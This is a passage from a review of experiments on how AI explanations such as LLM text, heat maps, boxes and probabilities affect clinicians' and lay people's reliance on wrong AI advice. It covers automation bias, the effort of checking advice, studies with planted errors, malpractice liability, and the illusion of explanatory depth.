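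The software was also an older type whose text generator had learned from sentences in real radiology reports, so its explanations kept the hedges that radiologists use, such as saying that a shadow "may represent" pneumonia. A current LLM can write longer explanations and adapt their wording to the reader. That could make them more persuasive or give the doctor more to check, but this experiment cannot show which.

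Kayser and colleagues made many comparisons between conditions and pairings, and with enough comparisons a few will look significant by chance. When they corrected for this, some effects were no longer significant, but the benefit of combining text with a heat map on the revealing and convincing pairings remained significant. The standard for right and wrong advice was also imperfect, because it was the majority vote of three radiologists who agreed only moderately with one another.

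After every film, participants also rated how useful the explanation had been in helping them decide whether the AI was right. Text received the highest ratings, but ratings for every kind of explanation were higher when participants had decided correctly, so their sense of what was useful had some basis. Kayser and colleagues found that the gap between perceived and actual usefulness did not differ significantly between text and the other kinds of explanation.

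Participants spent longest on films that came with text, averaging 42.8 seconds, compared with 39.6 seconds with a heat map and 36.0 seconds with advice alone. But reading text takes time, so the extra seconds don't show that anyone checked the film more closely. Reduced checking could still be part of the explanation.

### Length, wording and confidence

Kayser and colleagues compared text with pictures. Other researchers have used only text and varied its length and tone, which shows more directly what readers respond to. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 lay people to estimate the probability that an LLM's answer to an exam or trivia question was right. Participants saw the LLM's explanation but not the probability that the LLM assigned to its answer.

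The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by how often they would be more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People scored 59% to 60% with ordinary explanations, while the LLMs' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about the LLMs' errors that readers could not get from the text.

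In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote the explanations. Some were about 100 words long, some about 30, and some were only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on this with the long explanations and 57% with the bare statements, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured no real difference.

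People's confidence also depended on how certain the answer sounded. It was highest when answers began with "I am sure", lower with "I am somewhat sure", and lowest with "I am not sure". The researchers had assigned these phrases regardless of how certain the LLM was, so the phrases carried no information. When they looked only at cases where the phrase happened to match the LLM's internal probability, people's estimates were closer to the LLM's true accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with ordinary explanations. The researchers selected these cases from existing data and did not test a working system, but the result suggests that readers use meaningful expressions of doubt.

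Steyvers and colleagues' participants mostly lacked the knowledge to answer the questions unaided. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the LLM's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM's answer would have been right 39% of the time. A doctor reading an X-ray has independent evidence and the training to use it. Doctors may show the same effect of length on confidence, but they won't necessarily be as poor at spotting errors.

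Text explanations don't seem to need emphasis or strong claims to persuade people. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 lay people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw an LLM's prediction, either alone or with an explanation that the LLM had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers expected people to follow the prediction more often as the style became more persuasive.

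Marusich and colleagues found that only the neutral explanations raised reliance significantly above the level for the prediction alone. Reliance appeared to fall back with the extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the styles. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, much of the extra reliance seemed to be on wrong predictions. If the pattern holds for clinicians, a hospital could not avoid the problem by asking a supplier to remove emphatic language, because plain, reasonable-sounding explanations would still increase reliance on wrong predictions.

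People may also come to trust an AI partly because they have already agreed with it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI-generated answers with a source document to consult. When they also had an LLM's explanation, they accepted more of the answers and trusted the AI more than when they had the document alone. Yet they did not trust the explanation any more than the document. One interpretation in the paper is that people who accept more answers infer that the AI must be accurate. The same could have happened with the chest X-rays, where participants who agreed more often with the text system may have taken that as a reason, though a bad one, to rate it as more accurate.

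### When the reader can test the argument

Whether a text explanation hides errors or exposes them may depend on whether the reader can check it against the problem. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students, two on visual puzzles and one on verbal logic. In the visual puzzles, students worked out which shape completed a pattern.

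The first experiment measured the effects of the advice and the explanation separately. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing either an LLM's explanation or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the advice and was about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence on a five-point scale went from 3.66 to 3.61 with the advice, then rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The explanations made the students more confident but no more accurate. On puzzles where the AI's advice was wrong, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation.

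In the second experiment, 100 students each solved ten puzzles, and those with AI support saw six right answers and four wrong ones. One group saw the AI's answer with an LLM's explanation, and another saw it with the probability that the AI assigned to each option. Cohen and colleagues counted a wrong AI answer as corrected only if the student rejected it and found the right one. The third experiment repeated the comparison with 80 students and questions from the American law-school admission test.

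| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, LLM text | 84.2% | 16.2% | 3.95 |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 4.54 |
| Verbal logic, LLM text | 89.2% | 47.5% | 4.45 |
| Verbal logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 4.00 |

On the visual puzzles, students with text corrected fewer than half as many AI errors as students with probabilities (13 of 80, compared with 30 of 80). In an earlier abstract, Cohen, Feng and Bloch called this kind of result a "Persuasion Paradox" and stated that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from AI errors. They are more cautious in the revised paper. Each group had 20 students, who saw four errors each. The difference in correction across all the groups with AI support had a p-value of .055, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The two groups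 also received advice from different AI systems, and one system's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

The result reversed on verbal logic. Students who saw an LLM's explanation followed more of the right advice and corrected more of the wrong advice than any other group. Their accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for students who saw the AI's answer alone and 55.5% for those who saw an explanation written by a human expert. They also beat the AI, which was right 60% of the time. This is the effect that advocates of text explanations hope for, although students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

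Cohen and colleagues suggest that part of the difference may come from how well the explanation fits the task. A logic question and its explanation are both in words, so a reader can check each step of the argument against the passage. With a visual puzzle, the reader first has to translate sentences into shapes and positions. The experiments also used different LLMs and different kinds of probability display, so they cannot isolate the effect of this fit. If the suggestion is right, a text explanation of an X-ray would be more like the puzzles, because the doctor has to match words to a picture, while one of a patient's history and blood results would be more like the logic questions.

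In both tasks, students gave the highest trust ratings to the format they corrected the most errors with, so the ratings do not show a gap between trust and accuracy. That format was the probabilities on the visual puzzles and the LLM's text on verbal logic. The differences in trust were not statistically significant, but they do not support the idea that people always trust fluent text most.

Palod and colleagues tested text that readers could only partly follow. They gave high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, together with an LLM's answers, half of which were wrong. About 25 people saw each type of explanation. One type was the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which some LLMs write out before they answer.

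| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. People who saw the trace did better, accepting many more right answers and no more wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both, but the rise for wrong answers was about four judgements in 100.

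A second analysis fits the persuasion account better. After each problem, people said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the explanation helpful and 36% when they didn't, but they judged the answers correctly less often when they found the explanation helpful (56% versus 67%). The two groups of answers are not directly comparable, because most of the answers with unhelpful explanations were wrong, so people who distrusted them were usually right.

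### Radiologists with three formats of LLM advice

The strongest evidence against a general warning about text explanations comes from a study of specialists. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, were given 20 real cases each. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis.

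One group worked without AI, and the others each saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The standard output gave a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The differential diagnosis listed five possible conditions, most likely first, with a short justification for each. The third format explained step by step how the findings led to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in place.

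| Format | AI accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The results are given as ranges because Spitzer and colleagues reported separate figures for correct and incorrect explanations. Only the step-by-step format gave a significant gain over working without AI. It was 7.2 points better than the single diagnosis and 9.7 points better than the list.

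Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to the reasoning, which they think let radiologists see when the AI was wrong. The figures support this when the step-by-step text is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the single diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with the step-by-step text, and 25% to 31% of the time with hardly any explanation. Nearly 190 words of fluent medical reasoning did not make them better at rejecting errors. It also did not make them noticeably more likely to accept errors, in contrast to the chest X-ray experiment.

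Some of the gain also came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. Since radiologists followed right advice about nine times in ten, one more correct case could account for up to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point gap in accuracy between the two groups. When the researchers adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step format still did better. It had no significant effect when they looked only at cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but this excluded the cases where AI support had made the most difference, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit.

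Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted a right diagnosis about as often when the steps contained mistakes (94%) as when they were correct (91%). Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study also tended to accept right advice despite a poor explanation. Many of the experienced radiologists may simply have recognised the right diagnosis without needing the steps. Expertise also appears to matter in dermatology, where Lack and colleagues reported that experienced physicians resisted wrong advice with LLM explanations better than lay people did.

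The list of five diagnoses produced by far the most over-reliance, although a differential diagnosis is a normal part of clinical practice and should encourage doctors to consider alternatives. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still gave it as their answer in 63% to 80% of cases. GPT-4 put the wrong condition first in seven cases, and the right one was second in three of them. The lists averaged 209 words, only slightly more than the step-by-step texts, so length cannot account for the difference. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so doctors stop searching for others. That would explain why radiologists missed conditions that were not on the list, but not why they passed over the right one in second place. The lists also contained more errors than the other formats, and the additional errors may have been more plausible.

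Radiologists rated the three formats as similarly helpful, so a hospital that chose between them by asking its staff would not have learned about the problem with the list.

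## Automation bias and the effort of checking advice

A doctor may accept wrong advice because it is worded persuasively, but also because checking it takes time and attention. A doctor who expects the software to be right may skip the check, a problem known as automation bias.

### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation, where autopilots did not end crashes, partly because crews grew complacent. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, cites an argument by Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to use all the information they have. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, gives the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they act on a machine's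 wrong advice, and an omission error when they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

A doctor who treats a patient for pneumonia because X-ray software wrongly reported it has made a commission error. If the software misses a small tumour and the doctor therefore doesn't look for one, the doctor has made an omission error. Explanations are more likely to help with commission errors, because software that misses a tumour usually shows nothing about it that the doctor could check.

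PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a commission error in a hospital. A patient was due 300 mg of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, but the screen of the dispensing cabinet showed diltiazem, a heart drug. The nurse noticed that the screen didn't match the patient's medication record but trusted the screen. By the next morning, the patient had very low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

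Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed research on the problem from healthcare and other fields. Most studies found that decision support improved performance overall, but people often failed to recognise the new errors it introduced. *Black Box Warning* reports, for example, that when a computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from heart tracings, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

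Omission errors can be larger than commission errors. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then the same 60 at least six weeks later with commercial software that marked suspicious regions and scored them. The software missed 14 cancers. The median reader found about ten of these (71%) unaided, but only five or six (39%) with the software. Readers did better with the software on the 14 cases where it raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%.

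The software's scores may have helped readers with the false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, scored at only 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when unaided, and two did so with the software. Readers had no score to alert them when the software left a cancer unmarked.

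The eye-tracking gave only modest evidence that readers searched less with the software. On the missed cancers, their gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with it and 0.47 without it. This difference of about 6% seems too small to explain the whole drop in detection. Readers may have looked at a faint abnormality and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. The software was also wrong on nearly half of the cases, far more often than it would be in a clinic, and every reader used it in the second round.

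Readers can search less and still get better results. HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography* describes another eye-tracking study, in which readers with AI looked directly at 9.5% of the breast area, compared with 11.1% without it, and spent longer on the abnormal region. Overall, they became better at telling cancers from healthy cases. AI support helps readers when it directs them to the right place, but makes them do worse when it has missed the cancer.

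### When checking is worth the effort

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of earlier studies, found automation bias even among people doing one task at a time, although the bias had usually been attributed to handling several tasks at once. The affected tasks typically involved diagnosis, and the machine's answers were complicated to verify.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat checking as a choice in which people weigh costs against benefits, mostly without being aware of it. They don't give a formula, but a simple version of the idea is that a person checks when

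(perceived chance the AI is wrong) × (chance that checking catches the error) × (value of catching it) > effort of checking

In an invented example, catching an error is worth 10 units, checking catches 60% of errors, and the effort of checking equals 1 unit. If the doctor believes the AI is right 80% of the time, the expected benefit of checking is 0.2 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.2 units, so checking is worthwhile. If the doctor believes the AI is right 90% of the time, the benefit falls to 0.6 units and the doctor stops checking. An explanation that halves the effort to 0.5 units makes checking worthwhile again.

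The table also shows how many errors would remain in 100 films if a doctor who didn't check the advice caught no errors, and if checking never led a doctor to reject correct advice.

| Believed AI accuracy | True AI accuracy | Benefit of checking | Effort | Doctor checks? | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1.2 | 1 | Yes | 8 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.6 | 1 | No | 10 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.6 | 1 | No | 20 |
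| 90% | 90% | 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes | 4 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes | 8 |

More errors remain in the second row than in the first, although the AI is better and the doctor's trust is perfectly calibrated. In the third row, the doctor believes the AI is more accurate than it is because of an explanation, and misses 12 errors they would otherwise have caught. In the last row, the explanation has the same effect on trust but also makes checking easier, and the doctor catches those 12 errors. An explanation can therefore increase or reduce over-reliance, depending on whether it does more to raise confidence in the AI or to lower the effort of checking.

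An explanation can also change how well checking works. For example, looking only for the shadow that the AI's explanation describes is quicker than reading the whole film but can miss a wrong diagnosis. Suppose this quick check takes 0.5 units of effort and catches 30% of errors, and catching an error is worth 10 units. A doctor who believes the AI is 80% accurate still finds the check worthwhile, since its expected benefit is 0.6 (0.2 × 0.3 × 10), but catches six of the 20 errors instead of 12. The doctor may even feel safer after checking every film.

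This could be part of what happened in Kayser and colleagues' experiment, where participants took longest on films with text. People who only wanted to save time would have been quicker.

### Mazes with a highlighted route

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 online workers, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored unaided in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

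Highlighting made no clear difference to over-reliance in small mazes, which people could easily solve unaided, or in medium ones, where the researchers had expected an improvement. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and raised overall accuracy. Tracing a line through a maze that large takes much less effort than solving it.

To help, the explanation had to be easy to use. When the researchers replaced the highlighted route with written directions ("left, up, right" and so on), people followed wrong suggestions more often than with highlighting, and about as often as with no explanation. The directions described the same route, but people had to trace it through the maze step by step. Cohen and colleagues suspected that their students had a similar difficulty matching sentences to visual puzzles.

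Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to make the error impossible to overlook by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion, though each saw only about three. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up more for a highlighted route than for written directions, and more on medium mazes than on small ones.

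These results may explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations didn't reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that in those experiments, checking the explanation often took about as much work as doing the task. To check an argument about a reading passage, for example, a person has to read the passage.

The experiments tested the effects of effort and reward but not persuasion. To keep trust from affecting the results, the researchers called the AI's answers "suggestions" and gave no accuracy figure. They also inferred checking from participants' answers rather than observing it directly.

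The larger difference from medicine is that people can tell for certain whether a maze route is right by checking whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A heat map on a lung doesn't let a clinician check the diagnosis this way. Vasconcelos and colleagues call their explanations "perfect" and acknowledge that real systems don't provide perfect ones.

Higher stakes may not help clinicians as much as higher pay helped people in the mazes. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), an emergency physician's newsletter, describes a September study in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, possibly because they lacked the knowledge to recognise the errors. In the checking formula, a large value makes little difference if the chance of catching the error is close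 to zero.

Ashoo also argues that thorough checking can cancel the benefit of using AI. A clinician can quickly confirm that a cited study exists, but needs longer to check whether the AI has interpreted it correctly. Checking whether the AI's conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient may mean redoing the whole argument.

### Boxes and typical images on chest X-rays

An experiment led by Johns Hopkins University and published in *Radiology* in 2024 compared an AI explanation that doctors could take in quickly with one that took longer. The participants were 220 American physicians, most of them still in training, with 132 in radiology and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on six and wrong on two.

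In half of the design, boxes on the patient's X-ray marked the regions that supposedly led to the advice. In the other half, a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis appeared beside the patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. The researchers called the boxes local explanations and the typical X-rays global ones, although both accompanied advice about a single patient. Three radiologists on the team prepared the explanations, which were therefore probably better than much of what real software produces.

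Physicians first looked at the film without advice. They then saw the AI's diagnosis and explanation, and could accept, edit or discard the diagnosis.

| | Boxes | Typical images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy on wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The boxes gave a clear gain of 7.5 points when the advice was right. The 2.5-point loss when it was wrong was not significant. If we take both figures at face value, the threshold formula from the section on measurement gives a break-even point of 2.5 / (7.5 + 2.5), or 25%. Boxes would then be the better choice with any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time, and at the experiment's 75% accuracy their net gain would be 5 points.

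The loss on wrong advice is the uncertain part, since each physician saw only two wrong diagnoses. A rough calculation that treats all 429 answers to wrong advice as independent can't rule out a loss of ten points. A loss that large would matter to the patients whose films the AI misread, but it would raise the threshold only to 57%, so the overall advantage of boxes at 75% is fairly secure.

The researchers also computed "simple trust", their term for reliance without verification. It combines how closely the physician's final diagnosis matched the AI's with how quickly the physician reached it. Fast agreement gives a high positive score, fast rejection gives a strongly negative one, and slow decisions of either kind score near zero. Simple trust was higher with boxes than with typical images, whether the advice was right or wrong.

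Despite its name, simple trust measures behaviour, so it is a form of reliance. The attitudes measured did not vary with it. Physicians reported similar confidence in their diagnoses with either kind of explanation, and the difference in how useful they found the advice was not significant.

Fast agreement is also weaker evidence of skipped checking than the researchers' phrase implies. A box shows the physician where to look, whereas a typical image requires comparing two whole films, so some physicians may have agreed quickly because they had checked quickly. But physicians did not catch more wrong diagnoses with boxes, as they should have if boxes had made checking both easier and better.

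Every physician received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether boxes or typical images were better or worse than advice alone. The researchers also didn't record physicians' diagnoses before showing them the advice. When the advice was wrong, physicians misdiagnosed about three-quarters of the films, but some might have made the same mistakes without it.

### Giving clinicians wrong advice on purpose

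Other researchers have planted errors in the advice to see how far clinicians follow them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

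| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% correct | 19.8% correct |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% correct | 24.8% correct |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% correct | 45.5% correct |

The very experienced radiologists did better than the others on wrong suggestions but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. According to RSNA's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the software displayed its results with a heat map that could be switched off. The radiologists therefore had an explanation available, but Dratsch and colleagues did not test its effect. They also had no condition without AI, so some of the drop in accuracy could have come from the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions being harder.

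Doctors who know about AI's errors are also vulnerable to automation bias. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.

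Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The flawed set included three cases with sound advice. If the errors had no effect on those cases, first-choice accuracy on the other three was about 29 points lower than in the error-free group.

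NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that using the AI was optional and that about 70% of participants in each group consulted it. The trial compared ChatGPT advice with and without errors, and no group worked unaided, so it shows how much harm errors can do but not whether the physicians would have done better without ChatGPT. The result also can't be attributed to explanations, because the groups didn't differ in whether the advice came with reasons.

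In one experiment with planted errors, radiologists relied less on wrong AI advice when it came with an explanation. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Pesapane and colleagues in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI advice, and then with AI advice and heat maps. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the advice before deciding, they followed 36.1% of these wrong recommendations without heat maps and 17.8% with them.

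That is a large fall, and it fits the idea that a good explanation makes errors easier to find. But the heat maps always came last, after the radiologists had seen the same mammograms twice. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy to spot. If the heat maps reflected the model's original output, they could have conflicted with the altered recommendations, whereas the heat map for a genuine model error would tend to match the mistaken recommendation.

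Automation bias may be harder to find in routine care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, in which researchers tested whether doctors' notes differed when a chatbot had assessed the patient beforehand. The researchers could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's conclusions. The analysis did not isolate cases where the chatbot was wrong, so it doesn't show how the doctors would have handled an error.

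### Following advice without trusting it

All these experiments measure behavior, but people can follow advice for reasons other than trust. Doctors, for instance, have to consider how their decision will look if the patient is harmed.

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes two simulated malpractice cases that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues presented to mock jurors. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. Jurors sided with the plaintiff more often when an AI had flagged the abnormality (72.9% of the time for the brain bleed and 78.7% for the cancer) than when the AI had missed it too.

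A radiologist who knows this has a reason to act on the AI's findings even when they seem wrong, such as by ordering another scan. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which adds costs and makes patients anxious. The checking formula can include this legal motive. Suppose the doctor in the earlier example still believes the AI is right 80% of the time, but the legal risk of overruling it cancels 6 of the 10 units gained by catching an error. The benefit of checking falls from 1.2 to 0.48, which is less than the effort of 1, so checking is no longer worthwhile even though the doctor trusts the AI no more than before.

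Liability can also give doctors more reason to catch errors in AI advice, because they can't count on the software company taking the blame if they follow wrong advice. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more responsible than the AI's vendor, the health system or the regulator. The mock trials covered only missed disease, so they don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who accepted a false alarm and gave harmful treatment.

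Fear of being sued is unlikely to explain why the explanations differed in their effects in the experiments. Participants had no real patients and faced no lawsuits, and any defensive habits they brought from work should have affected every version of the software. In a hospital, however, liability could make doctors rely on the software more without changing how much they trust it. If they agreed with it more often after it began giving explanations, that would not prove they found the explanations convincing. A written reason in the patient's file might also make the AI's advice harder to overrule, though the mock trials did not test this.

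Jurors were less likely to rule against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, which would give doctors another reason to check if they have time.

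## Mistaken beliefs about what an explanation shows

A doctor with the time and motive to check an explanation can still misunderstand it. Most explanations cover only a small part of how a system reached its output, and doctors fill in the rest from their knowledge of medicine or of how a colleague would reason. This can leave them with wrong beliefs about how the AI works and when it fails (a faulty mental model). *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can produce such beliefs, which can lead to unwarranted trust.

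### Reading a reason into a heat map

Grad-CAM draws a heat map by estimating how strongly each of the network's internal features raises the score for a finding such as pneumonia, then colouring the parts of the X-ray where those features are active. A chest drain or a difference in exposure could raise the score, but a doctor who sees a shadow in the same coloured patch will naturally conclude that the software recognised the shadow as an infection.

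Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to make AI transparent, earn trust or reduce bias for decisions about individual patients. They recommended rigorous testing of the AI, both where developers built it and elsewhere, and cautioned against requiring explanations. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise the reasoning: users often can't tell whether an explanation of a single case is sensible, so they fall back on an unwarranted intuition. Cinà and colleagues defend explanations but largely accept this point for images. If a map highlights a kidney, they write, nobody knows whether the AI recognised the kidney or responded to something else in the same place.

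Specialists still overestimate what a plausible heat map shows. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review from August 2026, discusses software that predicts from photographs whether a patient's airway will be difficult to manage. If the heat map concentrates on the jaw, neck and other anatomy that an expert would examine, the review concludes that "the model is behaving credibly". But a focus on the right anatomy is only weak evidence that the prediction is correct. The review has better reason to treat a focus on the photograph's background as a sign of a flawed model, because relying on irrelevant areas is evidence against the prediction.

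### Feeling that one understands

People also overestimate how well they understand ordinary objects. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that their participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated themselves again. Ratings were lower after participants had tried to explain. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

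One proposed cause is that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works and wants instructions for pairing it, not an account of radio waves. A doctor who knows that the software flags pneumonia and colours a region could feel that they know how it detects pneumonia.

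Chromik and colleagues applied the idea to AI explanations in 2021. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), people who had seen explanations felt they understood the model but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) found a similar mismatch with Shapley explanations, which divide an output among the inputs that contributed to it. People overestimated how much these explanations would help them change an outcome or predict other cases.

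Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine lay people to find out how such errors arise. Participants saw three explanations of an AI's score for a credit-card customer and had to answer questions using one explanation at a time. They generally interpreted correctly what an explanation showed. When it didn't give enough information to answer a question, they rarely said so and instead made up a rule for getting the answer.

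One explanation listed how much each factor had raised or lowered the score. Four of the nine participants assumed that a factor that had lowered it should be increased, which doesn't follow. In medicine, the equivalent mistake would be to conclude that raising a patient's blood pressure would lower their risk further because their current blood pressure had lowered their risk score. Another explanation used curves to show how the score would respond to changes in each factor. All nine took the shape or steepness of a curve as a sign of how important its factor had been.

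Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably correct these beliefs, even though the information needed to correct them was now on the screen. Participants tended to settle on one explanation and use the others to confirm it, or ignore those that didn't fit. A doctor who sees a heat map, a written explanation and a probability might do the same, although the interviews included few people and no clinicians.

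### Heat maps that pointed at the wrong thing

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians can catch a faulty model when its heat map highlights an irrelevant area. They randomly assigned 457 American hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see AI predictions either with heat maps (226) or alone (231).

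Each clinician reviewed up to nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause. They judged the first two cases without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The next six cases included AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The last case included advice from a hypothetical colleague.

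The researchers built the biased models to respond to the wrong features. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The model's heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The table gives the change in accuracy from baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

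| | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the difference was not significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps could have done slight harm or recovered more than half of the 11.3 points lost, but they are very unlikely to have recovered all of them. The Hospitalist reports that when biased predictions came without explanations, most of the fall was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions that patients did not have.

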